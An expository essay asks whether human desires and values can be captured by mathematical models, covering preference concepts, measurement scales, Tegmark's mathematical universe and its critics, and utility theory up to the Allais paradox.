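# Can human values and desires be captured in mathematical or data-driven models?

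## What it would mean for a model to capture what people want

Mathematical models of what people want are common in economics, psychology and commerce. An economist may use a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred options. Survey researchers ask people to rate their satisfaction on a scale, and online shops infer tastes from clicks. The ambition is old, and *Representational Measurement Theory*, by Luce and Suppes, cites the discussion of measuring pleasure and pain in Plato's *Protagoras* as one early example.

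The meaning of the numbers has changed over time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists once largely agreed that people act in pursuit of pleasure, and utility meant an amount of pleasure. Irving Fisher and Vilfredo Pareto challenged this view around the turn of the twentieth century. Pareto argued that because nobody could measure pleasure accurately, social scientists should only say which of two options a person prefers. Preference became the basic concept, and utility became a way to represent preferences with numbers.

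Some philosophers think any mathematical or data-driven model leaves out something important about human desire. Others think better data or mathematics could in principle supply whatever is missing. Their disagreement is hard to settle because "want" can mean at least five different things, and "capture" can mean about as many.

### Desire, preference, choice, value and welfare

Take a smoker. Late one evening she wants a cigarette. She would prefer not to want it. She smokes it anyway.

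Her craving is a desire, a state of wanting a particular object or outcome. Philosophers disagree about what desire is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. On rival theories, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have come about, or for it to appear good to one. The smoker clearly has a desire on the first theory, since she will walk to the shop in the rain, but it is much less clear whether the cigarette appears good to her. So a modeller must decide what to look for even with desire, the simplest of the five terms.

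A preference is comparative: it is wanting or favouring one option over another. Most philosophers take the things compared to be propositions, roughly ways the world might be, and so nothing prevents one of them from concerning the smoker's own mind. She prefers a life without the craving to a life with it. (Philosophers call a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire.)

Everyday English uses the word "preference" loosely, and the philosopher of economics Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, distinguishes four uses. His dog prefers ground beef to dry food in the sense of enjoying it more. A politician who prefers one policy to another judges it superior, whether or not she enjoys it. Racial preferences in hiring favour a group without anyone having to like its members more or think them superior. A waiter who asks whether Jill would prefer soup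 or salad only wants to know which she chooses. For economics, Hausman adopts a demanding version of the politician's sense, in which a preference is a total evaluation that ranks options in light of everything the person considers relevant. A partial evaluation ranks them by one criterion, such as cost. Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, replies that economics doesn't need such an explicit definition. That may be right about working economists, but anyone asking whether a model has captured a person's preferences needs to say which sense they mean, because the answer differs from one sense to another.

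The smoker prefers smoking by the waiter's standard, because she smoked. Hausman's standard probably gives the same result. He holds that people's total evaluations determine their choices unless they blunder in carrying them out, so either she blundered or she ranked smoking tonight above abstaining tonight, with the craving counted in. This is consistent with her preference for being rid of the craving, which is a preference between having the craving and not having it. She can't choose between those options tonight, so a complete record of the cigarettes she buys could miss that preference.

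Choice is the easiest of the five to observe because it is something she does, but it depends on her beliefs and what the shop has in stock as well as on her preferences. Economists call a preference inferred from someone's choices a revealed preference.

Here, a value is what a person considers worth wanting, and she can use it to judge her own desires. If the smoker values her health, she can see her craving as a nuisance to get rid of, rather than as one more wish that might win or lose on a given night.

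Welfare is how well her life goes for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences describes three views of it. The first bases welfare on material conditions such as food, shelter and healthcare. The second bases it on the satisfaction of her wishes, and the cigarette satisfies one wish while frustrating another. Defenders of this view usually respond by counting only the wishes she would have after calm and fully informed reflection, but those are hard to work out from her actual preferences. The third bases welfare on a mental state such as happiness, so both the few minutes of relief and smoking's effect on her mood over the years count. The same cigarette could raise her welfare on one view and lower it on another.

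### Ana's two offers

Most people will side with the smoker's values against her craving, but Ana's case is harder. She is a cellist and a trained nurse, and she can accept only one of two job offers. One is a post as a cellist abroad, and the other is a nursing job near her ailing parents.

She desires to play, and she desires to be close by when her parents need help. These desires conflict only because of the jobs she has been offered. The post abroad is better musically, while the nursing job would let her do more for her parents. She values both her art and her loyalty to her family, and she doesn't see either as a craving she would be better off without. If she has a total evaluation of the two jobs, she has not found it yet.

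Ana's case also shows that preference and welfare can differ without any weakness of will. Suppose she goes home to nurse, entirely for her parents' sake and with no regrets. She may be doing exactly what she prefers overall, even though her own life goes worse than it would have abroad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people choose partly out of concern for others, for justice or for tradition, while a person's welfare is supposed to be about her. A notion of preference broad enough to explain everything Ana does is therefore a poor definition of what is good for her. Hausman (2012), in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, likewise criticises defining welfare by preferences and defining preferences by choices.

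### How numbers represent things

A representation assigns numbers, or other mathematical objects, to things so that relations among the numbers match relations among the things. For example, we can number the runners in a race 1, 2, 3 and so on in the order they finish. Runner A finished ahead of runner B exactly when A's number is smaller than B's, so the relation "is smaller than" among the numbers matches the relation "finished ahead of" among the runners.

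Luce and Suppes state the idea formally. Take a set A with a relation R on it, and a set A′ with a relation R′. The two have the same structure (they are isomorphic) if some function f pairs off all the members of A with all the members of A′, one to one, in such a way that

a R b if and only if f(a) R′ f(b)

for every a and b in A. In practice measurement theorists relax the one-to-one condition, for a reason given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*: different rods can have the same length and so share a number. In the same way, two jobs between which Ana was indifferent would share a number.

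Two problems then arise. The first is existence, or whether any assignment of numbers mirrors the relation at all. If chess player A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, no numbers can mirror "beat", because A's number would have to be greater than itself. Utility theory is founded on the axioms that a person's preferences must satisfy to avoid this kind of problem. The second is uniqueness, or how many different assignments would mirror the relation equally well. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by the answer to this second question, and three of its types matter here.

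| Scale | Example | Changes that lose nothing | A statement that survives | A statement that does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Places in a race | Any that keep the order, such as 1, 2, 3 to 1, 5, 90 | Bea finished ahead of Carl | Bea led Carl by as much as Carl led Dan |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | 43° is as far above 41° as 29° is above 27° | 60° is twice as hot as 30° |
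| Ratio | Length in metres | Multiplying by a positive number | This rope is twice as long as that one | This rope has length 12, with no unit given |

The temperature row can be checked by converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, which means multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. Both two-degree steps become 3.6 degrees, so they remain equal. But 60 and 30 become 140 and 86, and 140 is only about 1.6 times 86. The first temperature was "twice as hot" only because of where the Celsius scale puts its zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* uses this point to show why a theory of measurement is needed. Lengths keep their ratios in any unit, because zero length is not a matter of convention. Stevens concluded that, since inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, researchers should use only statistics that stay the same when one legitimate scale replaces another, as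 Hand (1996) reports in *Statistics and Theory of Measurement*.

People often average ratings of what they want without knowing whether the gaps between the ratings mean anything. Suppose Ana scores each job offer from 1 to 7, once for the work itself and once for the life around it. The post abroad gets 7 and 2, and the nursing job gets 4 and 4. The averages are 4.5 and 4, so the post abroad wins. But if the seven steps are relabeled 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8, 9, which keeps her judgments in the same order, the post abroad gets 9 and 2, an average of 5.5, while the nursing job gets 6 and 6 and wins. If Ana's scores express only an order, both sets of numbers represent her judgments equally well, and the result depends on the spacing between the steps, which nobody has measured. It might be possible to measure that spacing, but until someone does, these averages give no reason to choose one offer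 over the other.

However, something measured on a weak scale can sometimes be measured on a stronger one. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by which one scratches which, so only the order of its numbers has meaning, but other tests measure the hardness of materials on ratio scales. Similarly, a questionnaire that only ranks Ana's wants leaves open whether they have a strength that a better procedure would find. Luce and Suppes also warn against inferring more from the numbers than went into them.

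### What a model might do

Someone who claims that a model captures what Ana wants may be claiming any of the following.

- It describes the structure of her wants. If she puts the post abroad above the nursing job, and the nursing job above turning both down, the model has the three in that order.
- It measures their strength, for instance by showing that the gap between the two jobs is small compared with the gap between either job and nothing.
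- It predicts what she will choose.
- It tells her, or someone else, what to do.

A model can succeed at one of these and fail at the next. The numbers 3, 2, 1 describe Ana's supposed ranking perfectly, and so do 100, 2, 1, so we can't tell from either set how much more she wants the cello than her second choice.

A model can predict people's choices without describing what they want. If nine in ten people with ailing parents and a job offer nearby took the job, a program that stored only this fact would predict that Ana will choose nursing. It would usually be right about people in her position, though nothing in it would correspond to her ranking. A model that describes her ranking correctly can also make a false prediction. Ana may put the post abroad first but accept the nursing job after hearing a false rumour that the orchestra has hired someone else.

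Even if a model could predict every cigarette the smoker lights and measure the strength of every craving, it wouldn't follow from this whether she should smoke. To advise her, someone has to add a premise about what counts, which could be her cravings, her values, or her welfare on one of the three views. The same data would support different advice under a different premise. Advice can also be good when it predicts behavior badly. A doctor can be right to tell patients to stop smoking even if most of them continue.

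Some economists would dispute part of this separation. They take preferences to be only patterns in choice, so describing someone's preferences is the same task as fitting her choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who hold that standard economics does not address mental processes. This view keeps to what anyone can observe, but it leaves out preferences over things a person cannot choose between, such as a smoker's preference for being free of her craving, or anyone's preference for winning one lottery prize over another. The philosopher Don Ross takes an intermediate position, that an ascribed preference is real if it helps explain and predict behaviour in a way nothing else does. Even on the strictest behavioural view, a model that fits Ana's choices does not show what she ought to do.

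A bolder claim is that the model *is* what it describes. Ordinarily a representation is distinct from its object, as a map is from a river. The psychologist Joel Michell denies that this holds for measurement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on measurement, he thinks numbers are ratios between quantities and exist in space and time, so someone who measures a rod is estimating a number that was already there, rather than representing anything. Extending this idea to everything gives strong Pythagoreanism, the view that reality is mathematical. Ana's longing for the orchestra would then be a mathematical structure, whereas the more modest claims only require it to resemble one. Even then, we wouldn't know which structure it is or what she will do in the spring. And if Pythagoreanism is false, models of her wants may still be used to describe, measure, predict and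 advise, much as a thermometer works whether or not heat is itself mathematical.

"Mathematical" also covers more than "numerical". Luce and Suppes note that researchers use geometries as well as numbers to represent what they observe, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes representations that assign each option an interval instead of the single number a standard utility function assigns. Proving that no single number per option fits Ana would therefore not prove that no mathematical representation does. The main questions are which of these tasks a model could perform for someone in Ana's position, what her desires, preferences and values would have to be like for it to succeed, and, where it must fail, whether the obstacle is mathematics itself or the particular mathematics that modellers have tried.

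## The Pythagorean view that reality is mathematical

Pythagoreanism is named after Pythagoras, who lived from about 570 to 490 BCE and moved from the Greek island of Samos to Kroton in southern Italy. Historians know very little about what he himself taught. They know his school's doctrine mostly from Aristotle, who described it well over a century after Pythagoras died. Aristotle usually wrote of "the so-called Pythagoreans", which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pythagoreanism*, suggests that he had doubts about their connection to Pythagoras.

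The strong form of the view is that Ana's longing for the orchestra is itself a piece of mathematics, while the weak form is only that mathematics can describe everything real.

### Justice as a number

Aristotle gives his fullest account of the Pythagorean view in the first book of the *Metaphysics* (985b), a passage Fairbanks translated in *Pythagoras and the Pythagoreans* (1898). The Pythagoreans had grown up with mathematics, and they thought things resembled numbers more than they resembled fire, earth or water. They also found numbers in musical harmony. So they took the elements of number, the odd and the even, to be the elements of all things. They considered justice one property of numbers, soul and mind another, and opportunity a third. Elsewhere Aristotle says they also defined marriage this way.

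The Pythagorean Eurytus set out pebbles to show which number defined a man and which a horse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reading that makes this less childish than it sounds. Three points fix a triangle and four fix a quadrilateral, so Eurytus may have reasoned that some much larger number of points would fix the shape of a human body and nothing else. Another group of Pythagoreans drew up a table of ten pairs of opposites, with good in the same column as odd and bad in the same column as even.

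Aristotle objected that the Pythagoreans forced the world to fit their arithmetic. They considered ten the perfect number, so when they could count only nine bodies moving through the heavens, they supposed there was a tenth, a "counter-earth" that nobody could see. He also asked how numbers, which have no weight, could make up bodies that do, and how anything could move if the only underlying principles were the odd and the even, the finite and the infinite.

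Aristotle's complaint about their definitions (987a) matters more for values. He says the Pythagoreans took the first thing that fitted a definition to be the essence of what they were defining, as if "double" and "two" were the same because two is the first number that is double another. But four is also double another number, so one thing would turn out to be many. The same problem arises with justice, which they defined as reciprocity, according to Aristotle's *Ethics*. Someone might see a similar balance in four, because it is two times two, and conclude that justice is four. But nine is three times three, so justice would have to be nine as well. Even if justice does resemble a number, the resemblance does not establish what justice is.

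The *Magna Moralia*, an ethical treatise of disputed authorship that survives among Aristotle's works, says that Pythagoras was the first to attempt an account of virtue but went about it wrongly, because he referred the virtues to numbers (1182a). In Fairbanks's translation, this did not make any of the virtues distinct. That seems right, because someone who has learned one number for courage and another for justice still can't tell a brave act from a just one.

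Aristotle may have been attacking a position that few people held. His main source was probably Philolaus (c. 470–390 BCE), and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no surviving fragment of Philolaus says that things are numbers. Philolaus says that people know all things *through* number, which is closer to the weak form. On one interpretation, "things are numbers" was Aristotle's own summary of Philolaus's system. Other scholars think Aristotle understood Philolaus correctly, and that Philolaus did treat the number one as a physical thing.

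### Tegmark's argument for the strong form

In *The Mathematical Universe*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2007) defends the strong form in the following steps.

1. There is an external physical reality completely independent of human beings.
2. A complete description of that reality must be free of human concepts.
3. Whatever has a description free of human concepts is a mathematical structure.
4. If two structures are isomorphic, they are one and the same structure.

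He concludes that physical reality is a mathematical structure, and he means "is" literally.

The second step rests on the idea that if reality does not depend on us, a complete theory of it should also make sense to aliens or future supercomputers that lack our notions of "particle" and "observation". Tegmark calls such notions "baggage". Physicists already remove some of it when they describe a tree as an arrangement of atoms, and the atoms as a state of a quantum field.

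If they shed all of it, the words in the theory would be mere labels, and only the relations between the labelled things would carry information. The theory would then describe a mathematical structure, which is a set of abstract entities with relations between them. Tegmark's example has two entities, 0 and 1, and a rule for combining them: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 1 + 0 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. If we rename 0 "even" and 1 "odd", the rule becomes that two evens or two odds make even, and one of each makes odd. Every relation is the same, so Tegmark counts these as two descriptions of one structure. In the fourth step, he applies the same reasoning to the universe. If the world matches some structure relation for relation, he sees no meaningful sense in which the world and the structure are two things.

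Tegmark also offers as evidence how well mathematics works in natural science, which the physicist Eugene Wigner found mysterious. Tegmark argues that it works because physicists are uncovering a mathematical object bit by bit, and he predicts that they will keep finding mathematical regularities.

### Doubts about each step

Few people will object to the first premise. Solipsists reject it, and Tegmark notes that some followers of the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics may too, on the grounds that there is no reality without observation. The premise is harder to apply to wants, because Ana's longing depends on a human being, Ana herself. Tegmark treats observers as parts of the external reality, so "independent" must mean something like "existing regardless of what anyone thinks about it". That is plausible for a smoker's craving, but less so for a value, if what Ana holds to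 be worth wanting depends partly on how she understands it.

The second premise specifies what a complete description would have to be like, but doesn't establish that one exists. In *Our Mathematical Universe?*, the philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield (2014) nonetheless accepts that reality is independent of the human mind and that it must have a description without subjective ingredients, but he disputes the last two steps.

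He argues that a description can be free of human bias and still have content. Physicists describe the world by assigning objects values of physical quantities, such as mass and electric charge, whereas pure mathematicians study structures that involve no physical quantities. An objective description of the world could include physical quantities, in which case it would not describe a purely mathematical structure.

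Tegmark could respond that charge is nothing more than its relations to other quantities. Butterfield replies with a thought experiment in which one particle has a charge of +3 coulombs and another has −2, and the signs are then swapped, so that the first has −3 and the second +2. The laws treat positive and negative charge symmetrically, so the swapped particles behave just as the originals did. Yet Butterfield holds that the situation has changed. If so, being negatively charged involves more than having a place in a web of relations, because positive charge has a matching place in the same web. Butterfield admits that this isn't conclusive. Tegmark would presumably deny that the swap changes anything, since he dismisses properties beyond structure as having no observable effects. No experiment could settle whether the swap makes a difference, and Tegmark's third premise depends on the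 answer.

Butterfield's objection to the fourth step rests on a distinction between two meanings of "is". It can express identity, as in "a is b", where a and b are two names for one thing. It can also attribute a property, as in "Max is tall", where tallness is only one of Max's countless properties. A light switch allows two actions, leaving it alone and flipping it. Leaving it and then flipping it amounts to a flip, and flipping it twice amounts to leaving it alone, so the two actions combine exactly as Tegmark's 0 and 1 do. The switch has that structure but is not identical to it, because it also has other properties, such as a colour, a price and the capacity to break.

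Tegmark would say that the table of 0s and 1s describes only a small part of the switch, whereas he means a structure that leaves nothing out. But the third premise was supposed to establish that a structure can leave nothing out, so the fourth premise can't support that claim. The evidence from physics does not help much either, because physicists should expect to find the same regularities if Butterfield is right that the world has a mathematical structure without being one.

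### How little bare structure says

Relying on structure alone faces an older objection. Early in the twentieth century, Bertrand Russell came to hold that the most anyone can know about the external world is its structure. The mathematician Max Newman objected in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman, 1928) that any collection of things can have any structure, provided it contains the right number of things. Votsis discusses this objection in *Is Structure Not Enough?*.

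Suppose Ana ranks the post abroad first, the nursing job second and having neither job third. We can label three spoons A, B and C and define a relation by listing the ordered pairs it holds for: (A, B), (B, C) and (A, C). The spoons then have the same structure as Ana's ranking. So if all we know is that *some* relation orders three things from first to last, we know only that there are three things.

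One possible fix is to allow only real or important relations, not invented ones. But "important" is not a structural notion, and according to *Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited*, Russell agreed that relying on it would be fatal to his position. Later writers are less sure that Newman's objection succeeds. Votsis argues that Newman fails to show that structural knowledge is uninformative. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Russell. On the first, structural knowledge does reduce to a claim about how many things there are. On the second, we know the structure of the relations between objects but not which objects they are, which is far from trivial knowledge.

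Tegmark is partly protected from this objection because his claim is about what exists, not what we can know. He can say that the universe, unlike the spoons, comes with its relations already in place. But he then has to distinguish relations that are really there from relations that someone has merely listed, and it is hard to see how he could do that without bringing back some of the baggage.

An economist who models Ana's preferences is in a much better position because she starts with two particular jobs and the particular relation "Ana prefers", so her model is wrong if Ana in fact prefers nursing. A reader's comment under the blog post *Structural Representation Claims, Newman's Objection and the Glub Lemma* (2013) points out that Newman's objection disappears once we model chosen things and chosen relations under some description. But much of what we learn about Ana from the model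 comes from the word "prefers", which the economist had to understand before she did any mathematics.

Newman's point also makes part of the weak form of Pythagoreanism too easy to satisfy. A table of every choice Ana ever makes would be a mathematical description of her choices, and Tegmark shows how to encode any finite structure as a string of whole numbers, but we would learn little from the string. A description that was shorter than the full list and correctly predicted her future choices would be more interesting. Whether such a description exists depends on Ana, and no general thesis about mathematics and reality guarantees one.

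### What would follow for desires

Suppose Tegmark is right anyway. He illustrates his view with a simplified universe of particles moving under Newton's laws. Seen from outside, with past and future laid out together, the particles' paths look like a tangle of spaghetti, and an observer is a thick bundle of strands that intertwine in complicated ways. Ana would be one such bundle, and her longing for the orchestra would presumably be a pattern somewhere in it.

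To write that longing down, someone would first have to know the structure of the universe, which Tegmark says nobody has found, and then locate Ana in it. In *Shut up and calculate* (2007), his popular version of the argument, Tegmark suggests that a very simple final theory would describe a whole multiverse, and that we would need extra information, like a telephone number, to specify which universe is ours. The theory alone would therefore not even identify the universe in which Ana has two job offers.

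Next they would have to recognise the pattern as a longing. Tegmark thinks one of the most important questions in theoretical physics is how to work out, from the mathematics alone, what the world looks like to those inside it. He does not claim to have a complete answer.

One of Tegmark's own examples shows why this is hard. If we remove everything we associate with the words in "God created Adam and Eve", we are left with a set of three elements and a relation from the first to each of the others, and we lose the ideas of omnipotence and creating. If we do the same to "Ana wants the post abroad", we get two elements and a relation from one to the other, which is also what we get from "the magnet attracts the nail". Tegmark's remedy is to add entities and relations until they encode what was lost. That might work if a desire is a disposition to act, since we could add relations linking Ana's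 state to her beliefs, her packed suitcase and the plane ticket. But if wanting the post partly consists in its seeming good to her, it is much less clear that adding relations would ever be enough.

Representing Ana's longing with numbers would need yet another premise, because even in a wholly mathematical universe, quantities need not come with numbers attached. Tegmark notes that physical space fixes only the ratios between lengths, and the pattern that is Ana's longing might have less structure than length does. It could be enough only to rank her options, or it could contain nothing that deserves to be called a strength. The strong form of Pythagoreanism is compatible with all of these possibilities, so a survey designer can't use it to choose a scale or to determine whether Ana's answers or choices track the pattern at all.

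Finally, something can be mathematical without being calculable. Mathematicians can define relations that no computer program can evaluate in every case in a finite number of steps. Tegmark conjectures that our universe contains no such relations, although he concedes that virtually all historically successful physical theories violate this conjecture because they use continuous quantities. Even a calculation that would eventually finish may take too long for anyone to carry out. Tegmark thinks that deriving psychology from biology appears unfeasible in practice, and that the proportion of equations to baggage drops near zero in fields such as sociology. So even if his view is right, it provides almost no help in measuring what people want.

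### The critics of data as reality

*Truth is deeper than mathematics*, by the novelist and essayist Joanna Kavenna, begins with the idea that mathematical entities or concepts are the fundamental units of reality, which she calls "industrial-strength Pythagoreanism", a phrase borrowed from the philosopher Raymond Tallis. Her own target is "cyber-Pythagoreanism", a version she finds in predictive algorithms and chatbots, in which people mistake the quantitative for the qualitative or assume that they are the same. People can treat numbers as more real than what they count in this way without holding any theory about the universe.

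Her example is the fitness app on her phone, which shows that she has taken 210 steps today and prompts her to take more, rating 10,000 as good and 5,000 as not so good. The 210 is a count and may well be correct, but calling 10,000 good is an evaluation, which no amount of counting could establish. The app presents the two side by side, which makes them easy to confuse. She says she would change her travel plans if a novelist offered to fly the plane by imagination, so she isn't against mathematics.

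Gilliard and Culik, in *The New Pythagoreans*, compare enthusiasts for "Big Data" with the ancient school. They think people now take data to be the world itself, as the Pythagoreans took number to be. They quote the head of the education company Knewton, who claimed in 2012 that his firm collected 5 to 10 million actionable data points per student per day. Their main objection is that data are products of the categories people impose. Somebody decided what would count as a data point about a student, and may have left out the student's reasons for hating algebra.

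Gilliard and Culik also retell a famous story about the limits of number. The Pythagoreans needed every length to be a whole number or a ratio of whole numbers. But a right triangle whose two short sides are each 1 unit long has a longest side of √2 units, and no ratio of whole numbers equals √2. Gilliard and Culik interpret this as a gap between the world and any system for representing it. The story supports a more hopeful conclusion at least as well, because a mathematical proof exposed the gap and mathematicians eventually closed it by widening what they counted as a number. Modellers might similarly find a broader way to represent a want of Ana's that no single number fits.

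Their appeal to the logician Kurt Gödel is weaker. They write that his second theorem showed systems of arithmetic to be inconsistent, but it actually showed that a consistent formal system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. His first theorem showed that such a system contains statements it can neither prove nor refute. Both are limits on proof, and neither affects someone ranking two jobs.

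A related criticism compares data science with Neoplatonism, a later philosophical tradition that placed a perfect, hidden order behind the world of the senses. The critics object to how much authority models are given. A program may sort tumours into malignant and benign by fitting a boundary between two clouds of data points, with no account of what causes a tumour. Officials and managers may treat that boundary as truer than a doctor's experience or a patient's testimony, even if data scientists don't claim that it is. Similarly, if a program predicts that Ana will choose nursing, but she says she wants to play the cello, the worry is that people will believe the program about what she wants. Even a correct prediction would not justify that, since she might choose nursing out of duty.

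Jobst Landgrebe, a mathematician and biochemist, and the philosopher Barry Smith doubt that the predictions will be any good. In *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics*, they argue that a predictive model of any system relies on regularities in its behavior. They say most systems do not behave regularly, so mathematics will only ever yield predictive models of small portions of reality.

This argument is about prediction, so it doesn't refute either form of Pythagoreanism. A system can be entirely mathematical and still be unpredictable in practice. A double pendulum, in which one rod swings from the end of another, obeys a short set of equations, yet tiny errors in measuring its starting position can grow until a forecast is useless. The claim about "most systems" also doesn't establish whether human choices are among them. A commuter who buys the same coffee every morning is very regular,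 while Ana will probably face her particular choice only once in her life. We can find out how well learned models predict choices by testing them.

Someone who builds models could accept much of this criticism and reply that the user is at fault for confusing a model with what it represents. Kavenna's step count, for example, is still accurate if somebody uses it to judge her day. I think this reply is correct but incomplete.

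But it applies only when the map is accurate, and Gilliard and Culik's point about categories concerns how people draw the map.

One of their examples is a 2016 paper by Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, who used machine learning to look for facial features that separate criminals from non-criminals. Such a program learns from examples that people have labelled. If the labels partly reflect whom the police chose to stop, the program will learn that pattern too, and its output will mislead even careful readers. Models of wants can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a survey asks Ana whether she puts "career" or "family" first, and she ticks "family". The form records her tick correctly, but it has no box for someone who regards nursing as a career as well.

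## Preference orderings and utility functions

Suppose a better form asks Ana to compare her options two at a time, and she answers sincerely. An economist can turn her answers into a utility function only if they fit together in certain ways. Mathematicians have worked out which ways in results called representation theorems. Each theorem proves that if a person's preferences satisfy a list of conditions, called axioms, then some utility function represents those preferences.

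### From a ranking to numbers

When the list of options is finite, a utility function can represent Ana's preferences if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then she finds X at least as good as Z.

We can score each option by counting the options on the list, including itself, that Ana finds no better than it. Suppose she ranks the cello post first, is indifferent between the nursing job and a similar one at the next hospital, and ranks having no job last. The cello post gets 4, each nursing job gets 3, and no job gets 1. This method works for any such list. If X is at least as good as Y, then by transitivity every option that counts towards Y's score also counts towards X's. If X is strictly better, its score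 is higher by at least one, because X counts towards its own score but not towards Y's.

Neither condition is guaranteed. Some philosophers doubt that people can always rank their options, and psychologists have recorded intransitive choices.

Counting fails when there are infinitely many options, for instance if Ana's pay and her days at home could each take any value. In 1954 the economist Gerard Debreu proved that preferences over such offers always have a continuous utility function if they are complete, transitive and continuous. Continuity means that Ana's preferences never flip suddenly at the end of a series of tiny changes. Suppose a series of offers gets closer and closer to an offer X. If Ana finds every offer in the series at least as good as another offer Y, she must find X at least as good as Y, and if she finds every one of them no better than Y, she must find X no better than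 Y. Someone who would not give up the smallest amount of one good for any amount of another violates continuity.

But these numbers are only ordinal, so we still don't know how much more Ana wants the cello than nursing.

### Measuring with gambles

In a proof published in 1947, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to learn more from preferences by asking about gambles as well as certain outcomes. These gambles are called lotteries, and pL + (1 − p)N denotes a lottery that gives L with probability p and N otherwise. They assumed four axioms.

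- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- **Continuity.** If L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then for some probability p she is indifferent between M and pL + (1 − p)N.
- **Independence.** L is at least as good as M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N is at least as good as pM + (1 − p)N, for any lottery N and any p above 0 and below 1.

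Independence is the least obvious of these. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, illustrate it with a choice between snacks. Suppose you prefer an apple to a banana, and you can flip one of two coins that have the same chance of landing heads. Both give you chocolate on tails, but on heads one gives you an apple and the other a banana. According to independence, you should choose the apple coin, whatever that chance is.

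Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences among lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function u represents those preferences and assigns each lottery the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. This average is the lottery's expected utility.

Suppose Ana prefers the cello to nursing and nursing to no job. We set u(cello) = 1 and u(no job) = 0, which is only a choice of scale. Then we offer her nursing for certain, or else a gamble between the cello and no job, and we vary the odds until she can't choose. Say this happens when the gamble gives her a 0.7 chance of the cello and a 0.3 chance of no job. Then

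u(nursing) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

Decision theorists call this procedure the standard gamble. If Ana satisfies the axioms, her answer also determines choices she hasn't been asked about. She will prefer nursing to a coin toss between the cello and no job, which is worth 0.5. She will also prefer a coin toss between the cello and nursing, worth 0.85, to a gamble with a 0.8 chance of the cello and a 0.2 chance of no job, worth 0.8.

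Multiplying all these numbers by 50 and then adding 10 to each shows which statements about them are meaningful. The cello becomes 60, nursing 45 and no job 10. The gamble still matches nursing, because 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10 = 45. The gap between the cello and nursing is still three sevenths of the gap between nursing and no job (15 to 35, previously 0.3 to 0.7). But nursing's utility has gone from 70 to 75 per cent of the cello's, so that percentage is meaningless. Utility is therefore on an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius. We also can't conclude that Ana wants nursing more than a colleague whose figure for it is 0.6, because the zero and unit are set arbitrarily for each of them.

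Squaring the numbers gives 1, 0.49 and 0. This keeps the order, but 0.49 no longer matches the value of the gamble, which is still 0.7. So gambles provide the spacing that a seven-step questionnaire does not measure. Bowling and colleagues show that gaps can even be compared using preferences alone. Ana's preference for A over B is as strong as her preference for C over D if she is indifferent between a coin toss for A or D and a coin toss for B or C.

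### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the most famous challenge to independence. Four gambles pay the following amounts in dollars, depending on which of a hundred numbered tickets someone draws.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| B | Nothing | 5 million | 1 million |
| C | 1 million | 1 million | Nothing |
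| D | Nothing | 5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A over B because A is sure to make them rich. Many of the same people choose D over C because a 10 per cent chance feels much like an 11 per cent chance and 5 million is a lot more than 1 million.

No utility function fits both choices. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, 1 million and 5 million. Choosing A over B means that

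u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1),

and subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5).

Choosing D over C means that

0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) leaves the opposite inequality,

0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1).

The table shows the conflict with independence. A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. Without that column, A is identical to C, and B to D.

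The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in 1979 that people reliably violate expected utility theory in problems like Allais's, according to the philosophers Meacham and Weisberg (2011) in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*. Meacham and Weisberg conclude that psychologists have found better descriptions of how people choose, although some researchers still defend expected utility and no rival fits all the evidence. The rivals, including Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, are also mathematical. The Allais choices are therefore evidence against one mathematical model of preference, but they give no reason to think that preference can't be modeled mathematically.

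### Describing the outcomes more finely

Someone who chooses A and D can also defend her choices without giving up any axiom. If she drew ticket 1, she would get nothing under either B or D, but with B she would have turned down a certain million, while with D she was always likely to get nothing. The table uses the same word for both results, but she may regard them as different outcomes.

Her choices are consistent with maximising expected utility if we give regretful nothing its own utility. Suppose ordinary nothing has a utility of 0, 1 million has 0.9, 5 million has 1, and regretful nothing has −0.2. Then A has an expected utility of 0.9 and B has 0.899, while C has 0.099 and D has 0.1, which matches her choices of A and D.

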